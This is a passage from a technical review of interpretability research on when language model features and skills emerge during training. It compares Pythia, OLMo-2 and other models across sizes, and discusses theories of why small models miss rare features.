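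They also added up the capacity of all features at each checkpoint, using a formula equivalent to that of Scherlis and colleagues. The total fell and then rose around the turning point, eventually reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. They suggest that the model compresses its original features to make room for new ones. The total was lower in Pythia-6.9B, but they think this is probably because its dictionary was smaller, so the result doesn't show that the two models differ in superposition.

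In both crosscoders, most features start around step 1,000, but the results don't allow a finer comparison of the two models. The 6.9B model is more than five times as wide as the smaller model, but its dictionary had only a third as many entries. The dictionary therefore probably missed more of the rare features, which may also be the ones that form late.

### The output layer changes at about the same time

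He and colleagues found similar timing without using activations. They fitted crosscoders to the readout matrix, which has one row for each token, and followed how the rows changed over 32 checkpoints. The period of greatest change was from step 512 to about step 1,600 in 20 of the 21 Pythia dictionaries they tried.

They also tested the rows of Pythia-160M directly, without a dictionary, by training probes to recognize 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals. Median accuracy rose from 50% (chance) to 87% by the end of the model's training. All 35 categories were detectable by step 1,000, and accuracy on 33 of them improved most between steps 128 and 1,000. This supports the early date, because the result can't be a side effect of how crosscoders work.

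The rising learning rate may help explain the timing. In the 31-million-parameter models described earlier, each fourfold increase in the readout's learning rate halved the number of steps before its features peaked. We would expect this if features peak when the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far reaches a fixed value. During warmup, when the rate is still rising, this sum grows with the square of the number of steps, so quadrupling the rate halves the number of steps needed to reach that value.

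By the same reasoning, halving the length of the warmup would move the peak earlier by a factor of only 1.4. The researchers saw no effect when they halved it, but they could locate the peaks only to within a factor of two, so they could easily have missed a shift this small.

Early in training, the readout, which turns hidden states into predictions, lags behind the rest of the model. Replacing Pythia-1B's readout at step 256 with the one from step 1,000 lowered the loss on Wikipedia text by 1.50 nats. The same swap at step 512 lowered it by only 0.15 nats. The hidden states at step 256 therefore contained a lot of useful information that the model couldn't yet turn into predictions.

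### Simple features before complex ones

Several studies find that features for individual words come before more abstract ones. Ge and colleagues used simple rules to pick out three types of feature in Pythia-6.9B:

| Type | What activates it | Number found | When it mostly appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | A particular token just before the current one | 230 | Steps 1,000 to 5,000 |
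| Induction | A token that appeared earlier in the text, where the next token is likely to repeat too | 827 | Steps 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Context-sensitive | The surrounding context | 822 | Steps 10,000 to 100,000 |

The order of the first two makes sense, because a model can continue a repeated phrase only if it has recorded which token followed which. The late appearance of induction features is more surprising. He et al. cite earlier research in which large models develop induction heads, the attention components that do this copying, about 1% to 2% of the way through training, which would be roughly steps 1,400 to 2,900 in Pythia. Perhaps the general mechanism forms early, and features for particular kinds of repeated text form much later.

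Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 random features that emerged during training, on a scale from 1 for a feature specific to one word to 5 for a feature that unites diverse contexts under one theme. Complexity correlated with the training step at which a feature's norm peaked (r = 0.31). The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but complexity accounts for only about 10% of the variation in peak times. The result also doesn't directly show when features start, because a feature can start early and peak late.

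Xu and colleagues measured formation more directly, mainly in Pythia-410M. For each feature in the final model, they took the 25 tokens in context that activated it most and looked at the model's activations for those same tokens at earlier checkpoints. Their progress measure is

$$M_i(t) = \text{average similarity among the 25} - \text{average similarity among random tokens}$$

with both averages taken at checkpoint $t$. For features that respond to a single token, the measure was usually high from the start. For features that respond to a concept, such as user authentication in code, it started low and rose gradually.

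This method selects features from the final checkpoint, so it misses features that formed and later disappeared. It also shows mostly gradual growth, whereas Ge and colleagues found both gradual and abrupt growth. The two results may not conflict, because a group of activations can become more similar over many steps while a crosscoder feature for that group appears suddenly.

None of these results separates the effect of a feature's complexity from the effect of its frequency. A feature for a common word gets updates from almost every batch of text, while a feature for critical reviews gets them much less often. Complex features may form later partly because the training data contains fewer examples of them.

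### When grammatical features start to matter

A feature can exist for a long time before the model uses it for a particular task. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (*Crosscoding Through Time*, 2026) therefore measured when features begin to affect the model's answers. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 entries on sets of two or three checkpoints from three models (Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM), each with about a billion parameters. The main task was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject.

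At each checkpoint, they estimated how much removing a feature would shift the model's preference from the correct word toward the wrong one. This is the feature's indirect effect, $\text{IE}_i^c$, at checkpoint $c$. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total:

$$\text{RelIE}_i^c = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

A feature with effects of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.08 at three checkpoints has shares of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The formula ignores the sign of the effects, so a feature that hurts the model at one checkpoint and helps it equally at another has the same share at both.

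Pythia-1B's accuracy on agreement rose from near chance at step 64 to above 90% by step 2,000. These are the shares for some of the features that mattered most:

| Feature | Step 512 | Step 2,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
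| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early on, the model relied heavily on particular words and word pieces. Features for broader grammatical categories became important later, some of them long after accuracy had levelled off, so stable accuracy doesn't mean that the features have stopped changing. The preposition feature, for example, had almost no effect at step 2,000, when the model already got most answers right.

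The analysis covers only three checkpoints, so the preposition feature could have become important at any time in the last 98% of training. The effects are also estimates from gradients, although removing features selected using these estimates did change the models' answers.

Ge and colleagues used more checkpoints and found a similar sequence in Pythia-160M. In sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns became useful first. Features that mark the end of the phrase between the subject and the verb came later, and different features had the largest effect at different points in training.

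In BLOOM, a multilingual model, Bayazit and colleagues found that features shared by several languages often replaced features for one language as training went on. The shared features mostly linked European languages, and Hindi shared little with those languages beyond punctuation. Inaba and colleagues saw the same shift toward shared features in their Japanese and English model.

### Do a few early features carry the model?

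Stecher and colleagues argue that a small group of features forms early, lasts through training and performs a large share of the model's computation. They studied four layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They call a feature a persistent carrier if they could match it at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 persistent carriers in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one. By step 1,000, 73% of those in the smaller model and 59% of those in the larger one were present.

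The definition favors early features. An unbroken run of four checkpoints has to begin by step 40,000, so a feature that forms in the last 72% of training can't qualify. The researchers point out that the early share in Pythia-160M rises to 86% if the run must last five checkpoints and to 100% if it must last all six. But a feature present at all six checkpoints is present at step 1,000 by definition. The number of early features is 37 under all three definitions, so the share rises only because later features drop out.

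The first checkpoint after step 0 is at step 1,000, so the study can't distinguish a feature that formed at step 10 from one that formed at step 990. About a third of the long-lived features were already weakly active before training. The study also excludes any feature active on less than 0.5% of tokens, which would rule out one as rare as the Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues found.

The count of 51 long-lived features in Pythia-160M is hard to reconcile with the survival rate. About 3,200 features were active at step 1,000, and 43% of the quarter that fired most broadly survived to the end, which should give more than 300 long-lived features. An appendix mentions further criteria, such as being broad enough to include the firing patterns of many other features, which may explain the difference.

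To test how much the long-lived features matter, the researchers removed all of them at once and measured the increase in loss. For comparison, they removed similar numbers of broad features that didn't last as long, and of narrow features. These are the costs in nats, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
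| Broad, shorter-lived | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-160M, the intervals for the two broad groups overlap considerably, so this test doesn't clearly show that a feature's long life matters. The researchers report that removing the long-lived features raised the loss about 91 times as much as removing the narrow ones, but that ratio means little because the narrow features' effect is indistinguishable from zero. In Pythia-410M, removing the long-lived features clearly raised the loss more than removing either control group. However, removing the narrow features also raised it by 0.24 nats, almost half as much, so they aren't the near-zero baseline the researchers intended.

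In Pythia-160M, removing the 32 long-lived features with reasonably clear meanings raised the loss by only 0.001 nats. Removing the other 19, which mostly respond to fragments of characters and encoding errors, raised it by 0.91 nats, though the interval runs from 0.06 to 2.55. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the model's performance depends heavily on early, meaningful features such as discourse markers.

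A more convincing result is that the inputs that activate a long-lived feature settle early, while its direction keeps changing. When the researchers replaced the final directions with those from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, about as much as when they removed the features. Xu and colleagues also found that directions keep drifting after features have recognizable meanings, and Ge and colleagues saw them rotate slowly throughout training. The three studies use different tracking methods, so the drift is probably a real property of the models. A direction found at one checkpoint may therefore not work at a later one.

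### Single neurons during training

The dictionaries trained in these studies all describe residual stream activations, so they don't show what happens to individual MLP neurons. A feature could form at step 1,000 as a combination of 30 neurons and later move to a single neuron, or the reverse. There is very little direct evidence on whether neurons become more or less polysemantic during training.

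*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) followed units in AlexNet, an early image recognition network, as the network learned to recognize scenes. It labelled each unit with the concept whose location in images best matched where the unit was active. Units that detected objects and parts of objects began to appear at about iteration 10,000 of 300,000. One unit detected snowy mountains as early as iteration 2,446. Two others first detected roads and later switched to cars and airplanes.

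The number of units that match a concept rose during training, but this doesn't show that units became less polysemantic. The method identifies each unit's best match and doesn't measure what else the unit responds to. A unit switching from roads to cars may well respond to both for a while.

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) reports a similar trend in a small language model trained on chess games. A score for how well the model interpretably captures properties of the board generally rose during training, though it didn't closely follow the loss. Here too, the match for particular features could improve without any change in the typical neuron.

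*TopK Language Models* measures something closer to the selectivity of each unit. It calculates a unit's average activation for every token in the vocabulary, converts these averages to shares $p_v$ that add up to 1, and computes the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

A unit that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to 100 tokens has an entropy of about 4.6. The lowest entropies fell during training, so the most selective units became more selective. But these units are coordinates of the hidden state in a modified model that allows only 64 of them to be active at once in most layers. The training program phased in this limit over the first 20% of training, which could by itself produce much of the early change. Like kurtosis, entropy ignores what the tokens mean.

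The late rise in universal neurons that Nandan and colleagues found in GPT-2 supports the same conclusion, as do the late gains in Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks. These results concern the most specialized neurons, which are a small minority in language models. Before training, neurons respond to arbitrary mixtures of inputs, so some early improvement is almost inevitable. No study seems to have scored a random sample of MLP neurons in an ordinary language model across its checkpoints, so we don't know whether the average neuron becomes more or less polysemantic after the first few thousand steps.

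## Whether larger models learn features earlier or in a different order

The claim that large and small models learn in the same way can mean that they learn things in the same order, that they learn each thing at the same point in training (the same onset), or that they end up having learned the same things (the same final set). If every onset matched, the order and final set would match too, but models can share an order and a final set without sharing onsets. Suppose a large model learns skills A, B and C at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, while a small one learns A at step 2,000 and B at step 4,000 and never learns C. Both models learn A before B, but their onsets and final sets differ.

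Most of the evidence is about whether a model gives the right answer. This is only indirect evidence about features, because a model can learn a feature long before using it for a particular task.

### The order in which models learn skills

Liu and colleagues ran the broadest test of learning order, giving 91 short tasks to ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Fifty-three tasks are simple, such as naming a country's capital. The other 38 combine simple tasks, such as translating "hola" into English and putting the result in uppercase. For each model, the researchers ranked the tasks by the first checkpoint at which accuracy reached 80%. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

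The average correlation across all 45 pairs of models was 0.81, with a range of 0.64 to 0.93. Copying and simple pronoun questions came first, followed by changing letters to upper or lower case, then word forms such as plurals, and then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. These are some of the pairs:

| Pair | Size ratio | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B and 13B | 1.9 | 0.93 |
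| OLMo-2 1B and 7B | 7 | 0.80 |
| OLMo-2 1B and 13B | 13 | 0.72 |
| Pythia 2.8B and 12B | 4.3 | 0.91 |
| Pythia 410M and 2.8B | 6.8 | 0.72 |
| Pythia 410M and 12B | 29 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-2 1B and Pythia 1.4B | 1.4 | 0.92 |

Model size seems to somewhat affect the order in which models learn features. The 1B OLMo-2 model's order is closer to that of a similarly sized Pythia model, trained on different data, than to that of the 13B OLMo-2 model. But the effect depends on the accuracy threshold. At 50% instead of 80%, the orders of the 1B and 13B OLMo-2 models have a correlation of 0.83, almost as high as the 0.87 for the 7B and 13B models.

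The correlations also partly reflect which tasks models learn at all, not just the order in which they learn them, because the researchers treated all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last place. If two models failed to learn the same 30 tasks and learned the other 61 in unrelated orders, their correlation would still be about 0.69. Models did consistently fail some tasks. For example, they usually scored zero throughout training on tasks that combine another skill with spelling a word backwards.

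Agreement drops substantially when the threshold is relative. When Liu and colleagues dated each task by when a model reached a set percentage of its own best score, the average correlation was 0.53 at 50% and 0.50 at 80%, and the lowest correlation was 0.08. Besides the problem with weak models described earlier, the loss of ties may be a reason. Almost every task gets a date under a relative threshold, so the block of tasks tied at the end mostly disappears.

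As a baseline for models of the same size, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. They dated each language skill by when a model reached 90% of its final accuracy, which is also a relative threshold. For the 64 skills that the models learned above chance, the average correlation was 0.74. Relative thresholds can therefore give higher agreement, so the figure of about 0.5 suggests that models of different sizes and families do learn in different orders. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and checkpoints.

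Evanson and colleagues also found that performance on 95% of their tests began to improve within the first 300 steps, including on tests of skills that the models acquired late. At least in their models, the order of acquisition mainly reflects when skills finish developing rather than when they start.

Composite tasks usually appeared no earlier than their components. This held in 54 of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues checked, including cases where a composite and a component appeared at the same checkpoint. In 19 cases the composite appeared before one of its components, and in three it appeared before both. The checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, so finer measurements might reveal more exceptions.

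### Phases shared across sizes and architectures

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, looked at order more coarsely but in many more models. They analyzed over 1,400 checkpoints from models that included Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and small non-transformer models of two designs, Mamba and RWKV. At each checkpoint, they compared the probability the model gave to each word in a set of sentences with probabilities from simple counts. A 1-gram probability is how common the word is, while a 5-gram probability also accounts for the four preceding words.

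Every model went through the same three phases. Its predictions first came to follow word frequency, then shifted toward 5-gram probabilities, then changed more slowly. At the height of the first phase, word frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the surrounding words together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions.

The timing was less consistent. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but in a pair of GPT-2 models with 117 million and 345 million parameters, the smaller one went through them earlier. By the end of training, small models followed the 5-gram probabilities almost as closely as large ones did, but their predictions stayed closer than the large models' to those based on word frequency alone.

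These results strongly support a shared order at this level, partly because the order holds even across different architectures. But it's hard to imagine a model learning which words follow a four-word phrase before learning which words are common. Models that go through the same phases could also learn individual phrases or facts in very different orders.

There is much less evidence about whether internal features form in the same order. In the Pythia crosscoders, most features that emerged during training started around step 1,000 in both the 160M and the 6.9B model, but nobody has matched individual features across the two models and compared the order in which they formed. Liu and colleagues did link behavior to internal activity. They represented each task by a vector taken from the model's activations when it answered correctly, then used similarities between these vectors to predict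 a composite task's learning curve from those of other tasks. The predictions were fairly accurate, with an average $R^2$ between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. But they were made separately for each model, so they don't show that the features behind the tasks form in the same order at every size.

### Induction heads form at similar times

The best evidence that models of different sizes start learning a feature at about the same point in training comes from induction heads, the attention components that continue repeated text. If "Mary Smith" appeared earlier and the text now reads "Mary", an induction head attends to "Smith" and makes it more likely to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reported that these heads form abruptly during a short window early in training. Barez and colleagues put the window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The window didn't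 coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it also appeared when the researchers trained some of the small models on different data.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether size affects this timing. They trained GPT-2 models with 50 to 350 million parameters, added Pythia models of up to 7 billion, and measured how strongly each model's best head attended to the token it should copy. They dated the onset to the point where this score began to rise. Model size was the only factor in their analysis that didn't significantly predict the onset. Batch size $B$ (in sequences) and sequence length $C$ (in tokens) did, and the fitted number of training steps is

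$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

For Pythia, where $B = 1{,}024$ and $C = 2{,}048$, this gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. Doubling the batch size would make the onset 23% earlier in steps but 55% later in tokens. Two model families can therefore differ in timing because of batch size alone.

The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but the number of tokens per step varied from about 500 to 2 million, and over such a wide range the correlation could stay high even if some predictions were off by a factor of two. Pythia also has no checkpoints between steps 256 and 512, where the formula places the onset. I take the result to mean that model size has no large effect on when induction heads form, though it may have a modest one.

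### Other components of simple tasks

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed several kinds of attention head through training in Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B. For each model and checkpoint, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections between attention heads and MLP layers that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance on a task. They used four simple tasks, including completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject.

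Most models' induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, later than the 0.8 billion given by the formula, which estimates when the rise starts. The heads that copy the correct name in the Mary task appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, or roughly steps 950 to 3,800. These times are close together relative to the 300-billion-token run, but model size could still explain some of the fourfold range.

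On every task, increasing model size beyond some point didn't speed up learning. The 410M to 2.8B models learned the Mary task fastest, and the 6.9B and 12B models took about as long as the 160M model. The learning rate could explain the slowdown, since the 12B model's peak rate was a fifth of the 160M model's. Tigges and colleagues measured only behavior in the two largest models, because finding circuits in them would have taken too much computing power.

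The individual heads were less stable than the functions they performed. One head in Pythia-160M started copying names after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped after 30 billion, but the model could still do the task because other heads took over. Researchers who followed only one head or neuron could wrongly conclude that the model had lost a function when other heads or neurons had taken it over.

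Other internal measurements don't show a clear effect of size on early features either. More of the long-lived features that Stecher and colleagues tracked were present by step 1,000 in Pythia-160M than in Pythia-410M. But they tracked only about 50 such features in each model, so the difference could be due to chance.

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) measured how many dimensions a model's activations effectively occupy. In Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, this number fell sharply and reached its lowest point between training steps 32 and 256 on all seven sets of test prompts. The timing is similar across sizes, but the measurement describes the activations as a whole and doesn't show when any particular feature formed.

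### Larger models usually learn hard arithmetic earlier

The picture changes when tasks are harder. Billa also trained six small transformers, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight artificial tasks at three levels of difficulty. He counted a task as learned when accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints in a row. These are the numbers of training steps for some of the tasks:

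| Task | 405K | 1.8M | 7.4M | 25M | 85M | 151M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying five tokens | 700 | 700 | 400 | 600 | 500 | 400 |
| Multiplying one digit by two | 6,900 | 5,400 | 4,700 | 4,100 | 3,500 | 3,400 |
| Remainders, dividing by 13 to 23 | 16,000 | 9,100 | 8,100 | 6,200 | 6,000 | 5,800 |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 7,500 | 10,500 | 6,900 | 11,500 | 7,900 | 13,000 |
| Multiplying two digits by two | Never | 54,000 | 56,000 | 43,500 | 43,000 | Run stopped at 18,000 |

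Larger models generally learned remainders and multiplication in fewer steps, and the smallest model never learned the hardest multiplication task. All the tasks appeared equally often in the training data, so rarity can't explain why some took so much longer than others.

Three-digit addition doesn't follow the trend. The three larger models were trained at a third of the peak learning rate of the three smaller ones, and the time needed to learn addition jumps from 6,900 steps to 11,500 exactly where the rate drops. The lower rate may have hidden a benefit of size. It probably doesn't explain the remainder results, because a lower rate would normally slow learning and the larger models were faster. The addition figures also vary a lot between runs. In another run listed in the paper, the smallest model took 19,500 steps instead of 7,500.

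The advantage also depends on whether we measure training in steps or compute. The smallest model took 2.8 times as many steps as the largest to learn remainders, but the largest has 373 times as many parameters, so each of its steps uses far more compute. Overall, the smallest model learned remainders with less than a hundredth of the compute.

Billa trained probes on the final layer's activations to test whether they encoded the answers before the models could produce them. At the last checkpoint before the smallest model learned to add two-digit numbers, the model got 43% of whole answers right, while the probe got 75% of individual digits right. If errors were independent, getting 75% of digits right would give 56% of two-digit answers and 42% of three-digit ones. This result therefore isn't good evidence that the model already had features it couldn't use, although the gaps for some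 easier tasks are too large to be explained by the difference in scoring.

### Comparing countries in OLMo-2

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines a harder skill in models trained on ordinary text. OLMo-2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters had to say which of two countries has the larger area. To answer properly, a model has to retrieve both areas and compare them, but it can also guess the country that its training data mention more often, or always choose the one in the same position in the question.

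At each of 26 checkpoints, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted the language model's answers from how often it had seen each country name so far, the order of the names in the question, and the true areas. They then measured how much worse the predictions became without each of the three. If leaving out the true areas made the predictions much worse, the language model was probably comparing areas.

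At all four sizes, the models relied first on frequency and then on position. But only the two largest learned the correct method, the 13B model after about 1 trillion tokens and the 32B model after about 400 billion. The 1B and 7B models kept choosing by position.

The 13B model needed about 1 trillion tokens to learn the correct method, 2.5 times as many as the 32B model, which needed about 400 billion. Measured as parameters times tokens, the two models had used almost the same amount of compute by then. This may be a coincidence, because the token counts are approximate. Compute can't explain everything, either. The 7B model would have reached the same amount after about 1.9 trillion tokens, and its training continued well past that point.

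This evidence covers only behavior, and it compares model sizes on only one task. The researchers tested the 32B model on nine comparisons, such as which of two people was born first, with one version of each asking for the larger answer and another asking for the smaller. Frequency was the main influence at the earliest checkpoint in 15 of these 18 versions. The later phases mostly came in the same order, but some tasks lacked a phase, and even the 32B model didn't learn every task.

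### Do small models end up with the same features?

Models of different sizes ended up with similar mechanisms for the simple tasks that Tigges and colleagues studied. Pythia models from 160M to 2.8B parameters solved the Mary task with largely the same algorithm, though the 160M model lacked one type of head that the others used to detect repeated names. The 70M model never learned the task. Circuits in larger models had more components, but those models also have more components overall.

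Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, tried to answer the question directly for features, using all ten Pythia sizes from 14M to 12B. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 entries on the final 12B model, using its activations at the end of about 26,000 exam questions. They had a language model label the entries and kept those whose labels seemed accurate, such as "Newton's Laws Applications". They then checked which of these entries became active when they fed activations from smaller models into the autoencoder.

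Models with 160 million parameters or fewer activated under 5% of the concepts, while the 410-million-parameter model activated about 95%. The jump occurred at the same size for most subjects, including biology, physics, law and history. Business was the exception, with some concepts active even in the smallest models and stable coverage only above 1 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that models need a certain capacity to store these concepts.

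The controls aren't strong enough to support this conclusion. An autoencoder trained on the 12B model can't be applied directly to a smaller model's activations, because the two have different dimensions. The researchers rotated each smaller model's activations to match those of the 12B model as closely as possible. One measure of the match, which compares the angles between pairs of questions, was only 0.34 for the 14M model and rose sharply from 410M onward. The concepts appeared at about the model size where the rotation started to work well.

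The autoencoder also allowed only one active entry per question, so a low percentage means that nearly all of a model's questions activated the same few entries, or entries without a trusted label. This would happen if the model had no features for these subjects, but also if it had them and the rotation didn't line them up with the right entries. It would be surprising if a 160M model contained almost nothing that distinguishes a biology question from a law question, since even a program that just counts words can usually tell them apart.

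The same study's results over time raise similar doubts. At 25 checkpoints of the 12B model, the researchers measured how many of the final model's concepts were already active. The share was below 3% for the first 1,000 steps and exceeded 99% by the end. In between, it fell by 32 percentage points from step 20,000 to step 30,000, then rose by 56 points by step 40,000. It's unlikely that the model forgot a third of these academic concepts and relearned them that quickly.

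A better explanation may be that feature directions keep rotating during training, as several studies in the previous section found, so an autoencoder trained on the final checkpoint can miss features already present at earlier checkpoints. For example, an autoencoder that He and colleagues trained on the final weights of Pythia-160M's readout matrix reconstructed those weights well but failed on early checkpoints.

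The labels are a smaller weakness, because the researchers checked each one on only ten examples and some, such as "Free Radicals and Psychoanalysis", hardly describe a single concept. Without the probes and repeated dictionaries described earlier, the evidence doesn't show that any particular feature appears only above a certain size.

Behavior provides stronger evidence that larger models end training with a different set of features. Billa found that on a logic puzzle that requires putting several items in order, Pythia-2.8B scored 0% through step 10,000 and reached 50% by the end of training. Pythia-410M reached 28% at step 100,000 and then fell to 4%, so it had apparently learned part of the skill and then lost it. In a second case, the country comparisons in OLMo-2, the small models never seem to have started using the correct method.

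### Common features and rare or composite ones

Models of very different sizes learn common features in roughly the same order, at roughly the same time, and in roughly the same way. They learn word frequencies before longer phrases, form induction heads after similar numbers of tokens, and solve simple grammatical tasks in similar ways. The smallest models are partial exceptions. The evidence from model internals is also strongest for common features, although most of it concerns attention heads rather than features in MLP layers. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the timing is similar because all Pythia models train on the same text, so they all see the examples for a common task equally often.

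For rare or composite features, only the claim about order still holds, and it is less certain. Models of different sizes tend to learn harder skills in a similar order, but the agreement depends on the threshold for counting a skill as learned, and we can compare the order only for skills that both models learn. Larger models often need fewer tokens to learn these skills, and smaller ones may never learn them. This evidence is almost entirely behavioral, and a small model that fails might lack the necessary features or might have them and not use them.

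The feature studies in the previous section couldn't separate the effects of rarity and complexity. Billa's tasks were equally common, so his experiments show that difficulty alone can delay learning. Chan and colleagues show that the number of examples matters too. They trained models with only 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens of text, varying the share of the text that consisted of country comparisons. When comparisons made up 0.01% of the text, the models never learned to compare areas. At 0.1% they began to do so after about 2,500 steps, and at 1% within the first 1,000.

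These models are far smaller than the 7B model that failed on natural text. They may have memorized some of the comparisons, because the researchers tested them on countries that appeared in the practice examples. Still, a small model can evidently learn more of this skill than it does from ordinary text. Training on more common tasks can undo what the model learned from one rare example before it sees the next, and this may be a bigger reason for its failure than limited capacity.

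## Why small models fail to keep rare features

A small model may lack a rare feature because it has no room for it, or because training on more common text keeps overwriting it. Spacing the rare examples further apart should make the model do worse if overwriting is the problem, but should make no difference if lack of room is.

### Common skills come first

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a language model's abilities consist of separate units, such as a fact or the skill of continuing a numbered list. A model either has a unit or lacks it. Some units help with far more text than others, and the share of text on which the $k$th most common unit helps is

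$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$, the tenth unit is 25 times rarer than the first, and the hundredth is about 630 times rarer.

Networks learn the most common units first. If each unit takes up $C$ parameters, a network with $N$ parameters has room for about $N/C$ units, and the loss from the missing ones falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If the number of steps needed to learn the $k$th most common unit is proportional to $1/p_k$, where $p_k$ is its frequency, the tenth most common unit takes 25 times as long to learn as the most common one.

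In this account, size determines how many units a network learns but not when it learns them. A small network learns the tenth unit at the same step as a large one, but later runs out of capacity to learn more. This is consistent with induction heads forming at similar times across model sizes, but not with the evidence that larger models often learn hard skills in fewer steps. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks learn more efficiently in practice.

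To test the idea, they trained networks with 10 to 500 hidden neurons on 500 subtasks of varying frequency. Each subtask was to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd. Wider networks learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency, and each subtask had a fairly clear minimum width. The pattern was less clear in the Pythia language models, where the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping at one. Predicting most tokens may depend on several units of knowledge, or models may not learn in separate units.

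Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived the timing instead of assuming it. Their model gives each skill two weights, and the product of the two is the skill's strength $R_k$. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so learning starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off at the target strength $S$:

$$\frac{R_k(T)}{S} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{S}{R_k(0)} - 1\right)e^{-2\eta p_k S T}}$$

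Here $T$ is the number of steps and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The skill reaches half strength at

$$T_{1/2} = \frac{\ln\left(S/R_k(0) - 1\right)}{2\eta p_k S}$$

If $S = 1$, $R_k(0) = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.01$, a skill that half the examples need reaches half strength after about 460 steps, while one that 5% of examples need takes about 4,600.

The formula predicted when a two-layer network would start to learn each of five skills, using one constant fitted to a network that learned a single skill. Onset times in a small transformer also followed the predicted power law. In the two-layer network, each skill occupied about four hidden neurons. Common skills usually occupied neurons first, though in some runs a rarer skill did. The model behind the formula treats skills as independent, so in that model learning one skill can never damage another.

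The $1/p_k$ rule also depends on the training algorithm. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the Adam algorithm to train a network on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, not the ten times expected from the rule. Performance on it began to improve rapidly once the network had finished learning the common task.

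They explain this with a model in which tasks compete for the network's updates. If $u_i$ is the part of task $i$ that the network has yet to learn, then

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j + N_0}$$

where $N_0$ stands for wasted updates. Suppose the tasks have frequencies 0.9 and 0.1 and nothing is wasted. At first the rare task gets 10% of the updates. By the time the network has learned 99% of the common task, the rare one gets 87%.

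That holds when the network has enough capacity for every task. When the team gave a simplified network ten parameters and up to 100 tasks, it never learned some of the tasks. On others it improved and then got worse, because their directions in parameter space conflicted with those of more common tasks.

### Which features a network keeps

In May 2026, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, connected the competition for room with the loss of rare features during training. They begin with the standard formula for how loss depends on the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

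$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Unlimited data removes the last term but not the middle one, so a large enough model with limited data can reach a loss that a small model never would. This is only suggestive, since nobody knows whether the formula holds for unlimited data.

To find out what a small model would miss, researchers studied a network that learns a mixture of linear regression tasks. Task $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the examples. Its correct answer depends on several features of the input, each a direction at right angles to all the others, and feature $j$ has strength $\lambda_{k,j}$. An encoder compresses the input to $N$ numbers, and a separate decoder for each task computes the answer from them. The tasks share only the encoder, so they compete for its $N$ dimensions.

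If the encoder leaves out a feature, the squared error rises by $\lambda_{k,j}$ every time that task comes up. The average cost is what the researchers call the feature's utility:

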